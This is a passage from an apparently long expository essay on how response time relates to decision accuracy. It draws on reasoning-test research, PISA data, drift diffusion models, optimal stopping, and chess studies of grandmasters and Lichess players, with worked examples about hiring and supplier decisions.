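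Persistence is another possible explanation. On an untimed test, someone who keeps trying for three minutes will solve some puzzles that an equally able person abandons after one, and so will have a higher score and longer times. Gonthier's point that people who care more about the result answer more slowly applies here too. In that case the matrix score partly measures willingness to keep going, and we can infer little from the correlation about how fast the two people think. A manager might value persistence as much as ability, but it is a different trait and can change with the stakes.

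Difficulty also depends on the person. The twelfth puzzle may be routine for one participant and hopeless for another, so comparing their speed on it does not compare them at the same difficulty. Danthiir, Wilhelm and Schacht (2005), in *Decision speed in intelligence tasks*, gave 186 people tests of reasoning and knowledge and found that the relationship between ability and the speed of correct answers changed with the difficulty of the question. When they instead defined difficulty relative to each ability group, the speed differences between groups were similar at every level. They argue that this is the right way to compare the groups. If so, the switch at the ninth puzzle may be partly due to differences in people's own limits.

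Other research still supports a narrower version of the headline. Gonthier's review found that abler people tend to be slower on reasoning tests, and that able or motivated people spend much longer on difficult problems in particular. In an unpublished eye-tracking study of 159 people, those who looked at matrix problems for longer did better. So Schirner and colleagues' result is not a fluke of one data set, although the studies share many of the same weaknesses. The best reading is that strong solvers adjust their pace to the problem more than weak solvers do, some because they can make progress and some because they are willing to keep trying.

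### The same pattern in school mathematics

*Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* reports a correlation of −0.41 between ability and speed in the 2018 round of PISA, an international assessment of school students. Unlike the figure of 0.72, this correlation accounts for which questions each student answered, so a student who answers longer ones does not automatically look slow. In the bet described earlier, the more able of two students would be the slower one 63% of the time.

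The difference in time is too small to notice by watching a classroom. In the model, an increase of one standard deviation in speed shortens a student's times by about 25%. Given the correlation between speed and ability, a student one standard deviation above average in ability would typically take about 13% longer on the same question, leaving aside how hard the question is for that student.

A short response time also doesn't show whether a student is more or less able. In the model, a student somewhat below the level of one of the questions has a 20% chance of full marks on it, and a student equally far above that level has an 80% chance. If both work at average speed, the predicted median time is 55 seconds for each. The model predicts faster answers when a question is either well within a student's ability or well beyond it.

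In the PISA data, among students whose ability was below a question's difficulty, the slower half of answers earned full marks 11.2 percentage points more often than the faster half. Leaving out the fastest fifth of answers to each question cut the gap to 6.8 points, and also leaving out one question that required a written answer cut it to 3.3. So quick, careless answers from disengaged students and the time it takes to write a good answer explain a large part of the advantage of slow answers.

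The estimate comes from a single 12-question booklet in a test that did not count for the students. More skilled students may have been more willing to spend time on it. The correlation could be smaller in an admissions exam, where everyone has a reason to try.

### Whether to put a time limit on a test

A recruiter who uses a reasoning test to find good thinkers has to decide how much time to allow. Suppose the test has 30 equally difficult questions. Ines takes 45 seconds on each and gets 90% right, while Rafi takes 30 seconds and gets 70% right. Without a limit, Ines scores 27 and Rafi 21. With a limit of 15 minutes, Rafi still scores 21, but Ines answers only 20 questions and scores 18. Any limit under 17 and a half minutes puts Rafi ahead. The limit therefore decides who gets the job, yet a recruiter can easily set it for an arbitrary reason, such as how long the room is booked.

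There are good reasons to put a time limit on an intelligence test. Some people have spent more than an hour on the advanced version of Raven's matrices trying to solve every problem, and few recruiters can allow that much time. According to Gonthier, a reasonable limit does little harm to a test's reliability or its ability to distinguish between people, because most people still reach most of the questions and few would have solved the last ones anyway. Scores on the timed and untimed versions of Raven's correlate very well, and the ranking of candidates changes little overall. If the job also requires quick work, a limit may make the test more like the job.

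But a similar ranking doesn't mean that a timed test measures the same thing as an untimed one. Gonthier cites a meta-analysis of studies with Raven's matrices in which a time limit substantially changed how scores correlated with other abilities. He also warns that a limit can inflate a test's correlations with other timed tests, so a recruiter who validates one timed test against another may overrate both. Under severe limits people often guess rapidly, some more than others. Time pressure can also keep people from learning rules on early problems that they need for later ones. Researchers disagree about whether time pressure widens or narrows the gap between people with strong and weak working memory.

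A time limit penalises candidates for long questions as well as hard ones. In the PISA booklet, about 70% of students earned full marks on each of two questions, but the median time was 38 seconds for one and 153 seconds for the other. The questions are about equally difficult without a time limit, but under one, a candidate who reaches the longer question early has less time for everything after it.

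Older candidates are likely to lose more marks under a tight time limit. In Der and Deary's data, the average four-choice response took 539 milliseconds at age 30 and 729 at 69. In a review reported by Schubert and colleagues, 14 studies found that older adults demanded more evidence before answering, and eight found that they had longer non-decision times. Their drift rates were lower on some tasks and higher on others. A tight limit therefore penalises older candidates for caution and slower movement, which may have no bearing on the quality of their judgement.

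A sensible rule is to match the test's time limit to the time the job allows. If the work involves many small decisions that cannot wait, such as taking emergency calls, the test should have a similarly strict limit and similar material. A timed test of general reasoning is a poor substitute, because how fast people do simple tasks is almost unrelated to how long they take over hard ones. If the work allows a day or a week for a decision, as when renewing a supplier's contract, the limit should serve only to end the session. The recruiter can set it by trying the test on a few dozen people and extending the time until nearly all of them attempt the last question.

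Even then, people hurry, as Gonthier's participants did, so candidates should be told in advance that the limit is generous and that finishing early earns nothing. Bonus points for quick solutions would encourage them to hurry. Recording the times does no harm as long as nobody adds them to the score, and it can reveal that a candidate guessed through the last ten questions in a minute. The times are weak evidence of much else. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 puzzles with coloured grids. As the session went on, people started their solutions sooner while their accuracy slipped slightly, which the researchers attributed to familiarity with the task rather than any improvement in learning rules.

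When there are hundreds of applicants, giving everyone an untimed test may be impossible, and a short timed test is a reasonable first screen. It will reject some good applicants. If timed and untimed scores correlated at 0.9 and the recruiter kept the top tenth on the timed test, only about 69% of those kept would also be in the top tenth on the untimed test. Most of the mistakes would be close to the cutoff, so it is safer to pass two or three times as many people as the job needs and then give them the untimed test.

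## Judging one answer by how long it took

A recruiter has thirty test answers from each candidate, but the manager who asked about the supplier has only one answer from Mara and a rough idea of how long it took. Whether he should trust a quick answer more depends on two opposing effects. The information effect is that more time on a problem brings more evidence, and so a better chance of the right answer. The selection effect is that people finish easy problems sooner, so their quick answers come mostly from problems they found easy and were more likely to get right. When people set their own pace, the selection effect is often stronger.

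### One inspector, two patterns

Hana inspects parts on a production line and decides whether each one is sound or faulty. Half the parts are easy for her, with a drift rate of 2, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.25. She can't tell in advance whether a part is easy or hard, so she uses the same threshold for all of them. The formulas for the drift diffusion model predict her results at a threshold of 2 and at a more cautious threshold of 3.

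| | Right answers, *a* = 2 | Mean decision time, *a* = 2 | Right answers, *a* = 3 | Mean decision time, *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy parts | 98% | 0.48 s | 99.8% | 0.75 s |
| Hard parts | 62% | 0.98 s | 68% | 2.15 s |
| All parts | 80% | 0.73 s | 84% | 1.45 s |

The higher threshold makes her slower and more accurate on both kinds of part, which is the information effect. But at either threshold, she does best on the parts that take her the least time. At a threshold of 2, her right answers take 0.68 seconds on average and her wrong ones take 0.96 seconds.

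The model also gives the chance that an answer is right if it arrived after a particular time. For a given threshold, the drift rate affects the probability of answering at time *t* through the factor

cosh(*va* / 2) × exp(−*v*²*t* / 2)

where cosh(*x*) is the average of exp(*x*) and exp(−*x*). Dividing this factor for easy parts by the same factor for hard ones gives the odds that the part was easy. At a threshold of 2 they are 3.65 × exp(−1.97*t*), so they shrink quickly as the seconds pass.

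| Hana answers after | Chance the part was easy | Chance she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 71% | 88% |
| 0.5 s | 58% | 83% |
| 1 s | 34% | 74% |
| 2 s | 7% | 65% |

Here the response time is only a clue to what kind of part it is. If a colleague already knew that a part was easy, Hana's response time would not help them judge her answer, because she is right on 98% of easy parts whether she takes 0.2 seconds or 2 seconds.

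Telling Hana to answer everything within half a second would make her less accurate, although a supervisor who saw only the second table might do so. If she is still undecided after half a second, her evidence has not reached either limit. If that evidence is evenly balanced, she will be right 50% of the time if she answers immediately, but if she continues she will be right 62% of the time on a hard part and 98% on an easy one.

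Suppose the supervisor instead picks a random moment and makes the inspector answer with whatever evidence she has. She will then be right 70% of the time after a quarter of a second, 79% after one second and 85% after four. Fudenberg and colleagues expect this trade-off whenever the stopping time doesn't depend on the evidence so far. So for the same inspector and parts, accuracy rises with time when the supervisor chooses the moment and falls with time when the inspector chooses it.

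### When quick answers should be better

The example assumes that Hana keeps the same threshold however long a part takes. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) asked what threshold a person should use when every second of thought carries the same penalty. The answer depends on what the person knows at the start.

In the classical model, the person knows how far apart the two options are but not which is better. For example, a buyer might know that one of two machines is exactly 10% cheaper to run. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long time, she attributes that to chance, because she is certain the machines differ. She is as unsure which is cheaper as she was at the start, so the best threshold of evidence for choosing stays the same.

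In this model, the odds that an answer given at time *t* to a particular problem is right are exp(*v* × *a*(*t*)), where *a*(*t*) is the threshold at that moment. If the threshold stays constant, accuracy on that problem does not depend on the time taken. A slow answer draws on more observations, but they are weaker on average, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the threshold falls over time, slower answers to the same problem are less accurate, and if it rises, they are more accurate.

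People rarely know in advance how far apart their options are. In the second model, the person starts with only a rough expectation of the difference, described by a bell curve. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, she can conclude that the options are probably about equally good, so she loses little by picking either one. Each further second also changes her view less than the one before. For both reasons, the best threshold shrinks towards zero. Late in a decision, it is roughly inversely proportional to both the time already spent and the penalty for each second.

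Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, on average over many decisions, a person who decides in this way is more likely to be right when she decides quickly. Two kinds of selection produce this result, and together they always outweigh the information effect. Even on a single problem, a lucky run of clear evidence leads to an early and usually correct decision. Across problems, quick decisions come disproportionately from the easy ones, as with Hana.

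Differences in drift rate between problems are enough by themselves to make slower answers less accurate. Suppose a person's drift rates follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and she always answers when the balance of evidence reaches one unit in favour of either option. An answer that took one second is then right 76% of the time, and one that took eight seconds is right 63% of the time. The balance is the same in both cases, but reaching it slowly suggests that the options are close.

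The proof needs several conditions, and most of them matter when someone judges a real answer:

- **Her expectations must be correct.** If Mara is sure that the supplier is still as unreliable as last year, and its new management has fixed the problem, she will answer quickly and wrongly. Fudenberg and colleagues expect the result to hold roughly when beliefs are roughly right, but they have not proved it.
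- **The answers must come from one person, or from people with similar costs.** Someone who finds thinking tiresome stops sooner with less evidence. Among people who differ in this way, the quick ones can be the less accurate.
- **The decisions must be of one kind.** People expect houses to differ more in value than lunches, so they will spend longer on a house even if the two houses turn out to differ by no more than the two lunches. A quick decision about a house needn't be better than a slow one about lunch.
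- **The cost of time must be steady.** If it can change in any way during the decision, the theory allows almost any relationship between speed and accuracy.

Later work has also relaxed the assumption that a person knows both options equally well and that what they know about one tells them nothing about the other. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, show that quick choices are still better than slow ones when the options' values are correlated or when the person initially knows more about one of them. This brings the theory closer to a firm's choice between two suppliers who buy the same steel, one of whom it has used for years.

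There is also some evidence that people's thresholds shrink during a decision. In an experiment by Bhui (2019), shrinking thresholds fitted most participants better than fixed ones. Fixed thresholds reproduced average times and accuracy well, but only shrinking ones predicted how rare very long response times were. People seem to cut decisions short when the evidence isn't favoring either option.

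### Why a quick answer may mean a hard question

Response time can be a misleading measure of a question's difficulty, as Gonçalves (2024) shows in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*. Hana could not tell easy parts from hard ones, but people can often see at a glance that a question is hopeless, and then they may answer quickly without thinking about it for long.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each second of thought costs 0.1. A person who knows her drift rate on a question does best with the threshold that solves

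*v*² / 0.1 = *va* + sinh(*va*)

where sinh(*x*) is half the difference between exp(*x*) and exp(−*x*). The table shows what follows for questions from very easy to nearly impossible.

| Drift rate *v* | Right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.18 s |
| 2 | 99% | 0.52 s |
| 1 | 94% | 1.17 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 s |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.38 s |
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.06 s |

As the questions get harder, the test-taker's accuracy falls steadily, but her response time rises and then falls. Two of the questions take her about 1.2 seconds each, and she gets one right 94% of the time and the other 75%. She answers the hardest question almost at once because she is guessing. Gonçalves mentions that students who hand in an exam early tend to have done either much better or much worse than the rest.

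In the 2026 version of the paper, Gonçalves separates two cases. If people do not adjust their threshold to the question's difficulty, response time rises with difficulty, as it does for Hana. If they see the difficulty in advance and adjust, response time rises and then falls as questions get harder. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that people cannot see the difficulty in advance. Real decisions probably include both cases, so you can't tell from response time alone which case an answer came from.

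The same reasoning applies to ability. In Gonçalves's model, a more able person is always more accurate, but is faster on simple questions and slower on very hard ones. Schirner and colleagues found much the same pattern on the matrix puzzles.

Gonçalves proposes a different test of difficulty for cases where nobody knows the right answer. The test is to pay people an extra cent for choosing one of the options and count how many switch to it. Hardly anyone will switch on an easy question, because they are already sure, but more people will on a hard one. An employer can't easily do this with a contract renewal, but the manager can ask Mara how sure she is. In the model, someone who answers quickly because the question is easy knows she is almost certainly right, and someone who has given up knows she is guessing.

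### Quick and slow moves in professional chess

Hana's decisions take about a second. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, looked for the same pattern in decisions that can take many minutes. They analysed more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 in-person games between professional chess players rated at least 2,500, the level required of a grandmaster. They left out each player's first 15 moves, because professionals memorise their openings.

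To measure decision quality, the researchers had the chess engine Stockfish 17 search each position to a depth of 22 moves, then recorded whether the player chose the engine's preferred move. Stockfish's estimated rating is above 3,600, while the highest-rated human in August 2025 was at 2,839. The engine is not perfect, but it is much more likely than a grandmaster to find the best move.

The researchers compared each player's moves only with the same player's other moves in the same game, which removes differences in skill, style, opponent and form on the day. They also controlled for the number of moves already played and for whether the player was ahead or behind. A second analysis added controls for the time left on the player's clock, the number of positions the engine had to examine (a measure of complexity), and the gap in value between the best move and the second best. The table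 gives the results in percentage points.

| | Classical | Rapid | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each player | At least 2 hours | Typically 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Typically 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move |
| Moves analysed | 80,633 | 62,825 | 73,945 |
| Chance of the best move, per extra minute taken | −2.3 | −13.4 | −66.6 |
| The same, with the three further controls | −1.8 | −10.8 | −55.0 |
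| Chance of the best move, per extra minute left on the clock | +0.08 | +0.6 | +2.2 |

In classical chess, a player who took ten minutes over a move was about 16 percentage points less likely to find the best one than when the same player took one minute. The figures for rapid and blitz look much larger, mainly because a minute is a large share of the time available in those games. When the researchers sorted the moves in each format into ten equal groups by time taken, the chance of finding the best move fell steadily from the quickest group to the slowest, and by similar amounts in all three formats. Obvious moves played instantly therefore do not explain the pattern.

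An earlier working paper, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), covered only classical games and used an older version of the engine. It estimated a loss of 1.6 points per extra minute taken and a gain of 0.06 points per extra minute left on the clock, close to the published estimates.

Sunde and colleagues found the same pattern when they used other measures of complexity, such as the number of legal moves and the depth at which the engine first found its best move. The pattern also held when they measured how much worse the chosen move was than the best move, instead of whether it was the best, and when they excluded positions that followed a capture or a check. It held in the middle game and the endgame, and for both winning and losing players.

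### Intuition or hidden difficulty

In LMU's press release, *Complex decisions* (2026), Sunde explains the result partly by intuition. Experienced players often see a good move at once, and he suggests that players who don't grasp a position quickly find it hard to work it out by calculation. He also says that, with objectively measurable difficulty held constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". The published paper is more cautious and attributes the pattern mainly to difficulty that the player felt but the researchers could not measure.

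The two explanations overlap, because recognising a position makes it easy for that player. They differ on how much a player who does not recognise the position gains from thinking longer. If intuition is the only good guide, more time helps little. But if the position is harder for that player, more time may help a great deal and still leave the player less accurate than in a familiar position.

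The controls could miss much of the difficulty that players face. The number of positions an engine examines measures the work for a machine that searches millions of positions a second, and a position that takes it little work may still contain a move that people tend to overlook. To better capture difficulty for humans, Sunde and colleagues also used Maia, an engine that predicts which move a person would play. But their version imitates players rated 1,900, at least 600 points below anyone in the data, and moves that puzzle a strong amateur may be routine for a professional.

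Any single measure of difficulty also misses differences between people. In *Complex for Whom?*, Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) find that people differ in how complex they think a decision problem is, and that these differences affect what they choose. The chess study adjusts for each player's average pace and accuracy in a game, but not for a player's years of practice with a certain type of endgame.

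Some evidence suggests that intuition plays a role. The link between speed and quality was stronger when Maia's prediction matched Stockfish's best move, meaning that the best move looks natural to a person. A quick move in such a position usually means that the player saw the natural move and trusted it. But this is still a selection effect, because the position was easy when the player recognized the move. If intuition mattered most, we might also expect a stronger pattern among stronger players. The researchers found no evidence of one, but everyone in the sample was a professional, so this is only weak evidence that intuition doesn't matter most.

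A shrinking threshold could also produce the pattern, even if the researchers had measured difficulty perfectly. A player who has spent 15 minutes without finding a convincing move may settle for one she would have rejected after two minutes. Sunde and colleagues write that the standard drift diffusion model predicts better choices with longer decision times at a given difficulty. That is true if the player raises the threshold or somebody else sets the time. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that with a fixed threshold, the model predicts no relationship. The negative relationship counts against the simple model in either case, but a shrinking threshold, hidden difficulty or both would explain it.

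Other studies outside chess find a similar pattern or none. In *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* (Gill and Prowse, 2022), 780 students played a guessing game in groups of three for ten rounds. Each player picked a number, and the player closest to 70% of the group's average won six dollars. To do well, a player has to think about what the others will pick and what they expect others to pick. Students who took longer on average won more rounds. But when a student took longer than she usually did in a similar situation, she won less often. The researchers judged similarity by what had happened in the previous round, so here too a student may have slowed down because something about the round confused her. Scores on a Raven test were not significantly related to how long students took.

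In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) analyzed 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent change in accuracy when a person took a little longer than usual. Response time was typically a weak predictor of whether an answer was right, and the relationship may depend on the question's difficulty. The steady decline in professional chess therefore does not hold generally, and knowing only that Mara took two minutes instead of four tells a manager little about whether her answer is right.

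### Why the chess result is no reason to hurry

Suppose a player meets two positions that the engine rates as equally complex. She recognises the first and moves after one minute, with a 90% chance of playing the best move. The second is unfamiliar. She would have a 55% chance of finding the best move after one minute and a 72% chance after 11 minutes, so she thinks for 11 minutes.

The player's move on the unfamiliar position took ten minutes longer than her other move, and its chance of being the best move was 18 percentage points lower. That is 1.8 points a minute, the same as the published figure. But on the unfamiliar position, each extra minute of thought raised her chance of finding the best move by 1.7 points on average. If a coach took the comparison as advice and had her move after one minute, her chance would fall by 17 points.

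The chess data can't rule this story out, because the players chose how long to think. The one result about available time points the other way, since players with more time left on the clock chose slightly better moves. In classical games, an extra half hour went with a gain of about 2.4 points. But this too is only a correlation, and it depends on comparing moves that took equally long. In the 2022 paper, more time on the clock went with worse moves before the researchers controlled for the time taken and the difficulty of the position. Earlier chess studies that Sunde and colleagues cite also found that players did better with more time available.

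Some of the long thinks may still have been mistakes, because they left less time for other moves. Extra time can also be more useful outside chess. A chess player sees the whole position from the start and may not look anything up, whereas Mara could spend another ten minutes reading the supplier's delivery record. To find out whether hurrying helps or harms, researchers have to control how long people have to decide, as they do in experiments on time pressure.

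## Deciding how long to think and when to trust the first answer

Mara has recommended a one-year renewal, and the manager can accept her answer or ask her to spend the afternoon on it. More thought would probably improve the answer, but she could spend that time on something else. In principle, she should continue as long as the expected improvement is worth more than what she could otherwise do with the time.

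### A rule for when to stop

To apply this rule, we need some idea of how quickly thought improves an answer. Suppose the firm must choose between two suppliers, and after *t* hours of thought the chance of choosing the better one is

*p*(*t*) = 0.5 + 0.45 × (1 − exp(−*t*/*k*))

With no thought, the chance of choosing correctly is 50%. It rises with thought, quickly at first and then more slowly, but never passes 95% because some facts will come out only after the contract starts. A person makes 63% of their possible improvement in *k* hours, so a larger *k* means slower thinking. Say that *k* is 1 for Mara and 2 for Tom, so she does in one hour what takes him two. An hour of either person's time costs $20.

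The answer also depends on the stake, *S*, which is how much more the right choice is worth than the wrong one. After *t* hours, further thought is worth *S* × (0.45/*k*) × exp(−*t*/*k*) dollars an hour. The best time to stop is when this falls to $20:

*t* = *k* × ln(0.45*S* / 20*k*)

If the result is negative, the person should choose at once.

| | Stops after | Chance of the right choice | Gain over a coin toss, after paying for the time |
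|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of $1,000, Mara | 3.1 hours | 93% | $368 |
| Stake of $1,000, Tom | 4.8 hours | 91% | $313 |
| Stake of $100, Mara | 0.81 hours | 75% | $8.80 |
| Stake of $100, Tom | 0.24 hours | 55% | $0.29 |

The faster thinker, Mara, spends less time than Tom on the large decision and more time on the small one. When $1,000 is at stake, both have good reason to think for hours, but Mara gets through the useful part sooner. After 3.1 hours, another hour is worth $20 to her and $47 to Tom. When $100 is at stake, Tom's thinking is worth $22.50 an hour at the start, barely more than the $20 it costs, so he soon gives up, like the test-taker in Gonçalves's model who guesses at a nearly impossible question. Mara's thinking starts at $45 an hour, so she continues for longer. At a stake of $178, both would think for about 1.4 hours. Tom should not spend any time thinking when the stake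 is below $89, and the threshold for Mara is $44.

Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, quotes Jeff Bezos's advice to Amazon's shareholders that most decisions should be made with around 70% of the information you would like to have. In this example, no single percentage would suit every decision. At the higher stake, Mara should stop after making 96% of her possible improvement, and Tom after 91% of his. At the lower stake, the figures are 56% and 11%.

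People don't need to find the exact stopping point. With $1,000 at stake, Mara loses about $14 if she stops an hour too early and $7 if she stops an hour too late. Treating a small decision like a large one is much worse. If she spent 3.1 hours on the $100 decision, the time would cost $62 and she would end up $19 worse off than if she had tossed a coin.

The formula works because each hour of thought is worth less than the one before, but some work is useful only once it is finished. Suppose it takes three hours to get a supplier's delivery record, and reading it would raise the chance of a good choice from 60% to 90%. The first two hours add nothing, so someone who applied the rule hour by hour would stop immediately. But the whole plan costs $60 and is worth $300 when the stake is $1,000. The right comparison is between deciding now and the best available plan for continuing.

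The cost of an hour can also be much more than a salary, for instance if a rival may act first.

### Whether people follow the rule

People rarely know their own *p*(*t*), but they might still behave roughly as the rule recommends. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on 12.5 million games from the site Lichess. They ran the engine Stockfish twice on each position, once looking a single move ahead, to approximate what a player would choose without planning, and once looking 15 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. They measured the benefit of thinking as how much the deeper search's move improved the chance of winning over the shallower search's move.

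In all 11 time formats, players spent longer on moves where thinking had a larger benefit. When the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points, the average move took about 0.7 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit a little more closely. Within a single player's game, the correlation between time and benefit was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

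A player can't know what a calculation will reveal before doing it, so the researchers built a second measure, the expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and a closer look could change their order. It predicted players' thinking times better than the actual benefit did. As the rule recommends, players thought longer when the choice had looked uncertain, even if the deep search confirmed the obvious move. If Mara spends 20 minutes checking her recommendation and finds nothing wrong, the check may still have been worthwhile.

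Russek and colleagues also measured how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down. Using a second lowers that chance only slightly when there is plenty of time left, but a lot when there isn't. They used this to work out how long players should think, and the results were similar to what players did. Players thought longer when the benefits were larger and in slower games, but they did not speed up as much as they should have when their clocks ran low.

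This shows that people adjust their thinking time in the right direction, but not that they think for the right amount of time. Howard tested whether they do, using about 68 million Lichess moves from April 2017. He estimated how much losing a second lowered a player's chance of winning. He also matched moves by the same player, at the same point in a game and with a similar evaluation, in a faster and a slower format, to measure how much the extra time in the slower format improved the moves. If players use their time well, the last second spent on a move should improve it enough to make up for the lost clock time.

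For the strongest players, Howard could not detect a difference between the benefit of the last second spent on a move and the loss from having one second less for later moves. Weaker players thought too long, mainly in the fast formats, and so did players with little time left. In 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games, the benefit was about half the loss. He roughly estimates from this that players in those formats spent about 40% too long on their moves. The five-minute result is shaky because it is not significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran. The least skilled players in the fastest games were furthest off, with a loss three to six times the estimated benefit.

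In one-minute games, Lichess beeps and turns the clock red when a player has 10 seconds left. After this warning, players moved faster and made larger mistakes, and weaker players reacted more strongly. Howard argues that speeding up probably still improved their chances of winning, because these players had been spending too long on their moves. He can't rule out that the warning made them hurry too much.

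The finding for strong players is less certain than it sounds, since failing to detect a mistake does not prove there was none. Howard also can't say why strong players manage their time better. They play more than twice as much as the weakest players, so they may have learned to do so through practice, or people who manage time well may become strong players.

Another way to stop thinking is to accept the first option that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. It requires no estimate of how much more thought would help. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, looked for satisficing in about 227 million endgame moves by experienced players on the chess site Lichess. Computers have solved endgames with up to six pieces, so the researchers knew whether each move would win, draw or lose with perfect play.

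Researchers devised a test to separate satisficers, who take the first option that seems good enough, from people who compare options and pick the best. The test uses positions with two winning moves, one simple and one complicated, and looks at what happens when the complicated move becomes even harder to judge. A player who compares all the moves will misjudge the complicated one more often, sometimes as far better than it is, and so will choose the simple move less. A satisficer will more often fail to see that the complicated move is good enough, and so will choose the simple move more. Players' choices matched the prediction for satisficers. For more than 80% of players with at least 1,000 recorded choices, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the player was picking the best-looking move.

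This is not necessarily a fault. In a solved endgame, someone who has found a winning move gains little by looking for another, so stopping there also follows the cost-benefit rule. But in the supplier decision, one acceptable supplier may be much better than another, so a satisficer should set a higher standard when more is at stake.

### What a time limit does to experts and novices

The 2026 chess study that LMU publicised found that professionals' quicker moves were better, but the players had chosen how long to think. When the clock sets the limit, less time generally means worse moves. Russek and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which both experts and novices tended to find better moves when they had more time. In one, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst in 2003 used a chess program to count blunders by the same 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made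 substantially more blunders in the rapid games, and their blunders were larger. In another, Moxley and colleagues in 2012 compared the moves players first preferred with the moves they chose after deliberating. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating, on easy and difficult problems. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, including seven world champions, in which serious time pressure made blunders more likely.

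The loss in decision quality from having less time can be fairly small. In *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, Carow and Witzig (2024) studied the six World Cups from 2013 to 2023, in which players who tie must play each other again with less time. Because the tournament rules set the time, this is close to an experiment on some of the best players in the world. The table shows how often they played the engine's preferred move.

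| | Starting time for each player | Added time per move | Engine's preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 90 minutes | 30 seconds | 51% |
| Rapid | 25 minutes | 10 seconds | 49% |
| Slow blitz | 10 minutes | 10 seconds | 47% |
| Fast blitz | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 45% |

With an eighteenth of the starting time, grandmasters' share of best moves fell by six percentage points. These are raw averages, and the positions may have differed between formats, although Carow and Witzig left out forced and obvious moves. The figures suggest that grandmasters can use most of what they know about a position within seconds.

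Time pressure also led players to choose safer moves, especially in games they had to win to stay in the tournament. Carow and Witzig called a move risky if the difficulty of the next position depended heavily on the opponent's reply. They estimated difficulty with a neural network, trained on about two million professional games, that predicted how large a mistake a strong human would make in each position. Choosing safer moves might be sensible, because a player with little time left may be unable to handle complications later. But a manager who sets a tight deadline may get a recommendation that is more cautious as well as less accurate.

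Researchers disagree about how much experts rely on quick recognition. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon argued that they rely on it heavily, partly because the world champion Garry Kasparov lost only about 100 rating points when he played several strong opponents at once, with far less time for each move. That is still a noticeable loss, since a player rated 100 points above an opponent would expect to win 64% of the time. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, remark that the loss would have put Kasparov around tenth in the world.

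Van Harreveld and colleagues also tested whether strong chess players depend mainly on quick recognition. If they do, they should suffer less than weak players when time is short, and their advantage should grow. Instead, their advantage shrank in both online games and world championship matches, where the difference in rating between two players predicted the result less well as the time limit tightened. The researchers conclude that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Another possible explanation is that fast games involve more luck, since either player may blunder or run out of time.

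Other studies disagree about who gains most from extra time. In *Complexity and Choice* (2022), an earlier version of their endgame paper, Salant and Spenkuch found that skill and time both reduced the harm done by complexity. *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* (2022), a summary of that paper by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that better players benefited more from extra time. But in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues found larger gains for weaker players. They compared two positions that thousands of Lichess players had reached in games with different time limits. In one, the obvious move was also the best, and extra time did not improve the moves. In the other, the best move required looking ahead, and moves improved with more time up to a point. The weaker players improved most because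 the stronger ones already played well in the fastest games.

These results are compatible if the benefit of extra time depends on how hard the problem is for that person. Strong players find the answer to a fairly hard position at once, while weaker players need time. In a very hard position, strong players need time, and weaker players wouldn't find the answer however long they had. Similarly, an extra hour on a routine renewal would help a new colleague more than Mara, but on an unusual one it would probably help Mara more.

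Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment with a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. When players had more time for each move, they planned further ahead but did not play any better. One suggested reason is that they also overlooked more.

Skill and difficulty often affect decision quality more than the time available. In Howard's data, the weakest fifth of players made larger mistakes with 15 minutes for the game than the strongest fifth made with 30 seconds. Collins's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes research in which the difficulty of the position explained mistakes better than either skill or time pressure. So giving an important decision to a better-qualified person, or breaking it into easier questions, may help more than allowing more time.

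### When experts should take their first idea

In 2003 Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed that experienced people often follow a "take the first" heuristic, in which they think of only a few options and choose the first. This would be sensible if good options came to mind before bad ones, because thinking longer would then be unlikely to produce a better one.

Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested the idea on 34 chess players, including a group of grandmasters. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other good moves, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Players often returned to their first move, and the quality of the listed moves fell from the first to the second to the third. The strongest group chose equally good moves with and without time pressure,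 while the others did better with more time. With only about ten players in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of extra time for the strongest.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the procedure with 92 mostly weaker players and got mixed results. The first moves were not significantly better than the later ones. Players kept their first move as the final choice in 37.3% of cases, which the researchers interpret as evidence for the heuristic. This is weak evidence, because someone who listed two or three moves and picked one at random would keep the first between a third and half of the time.

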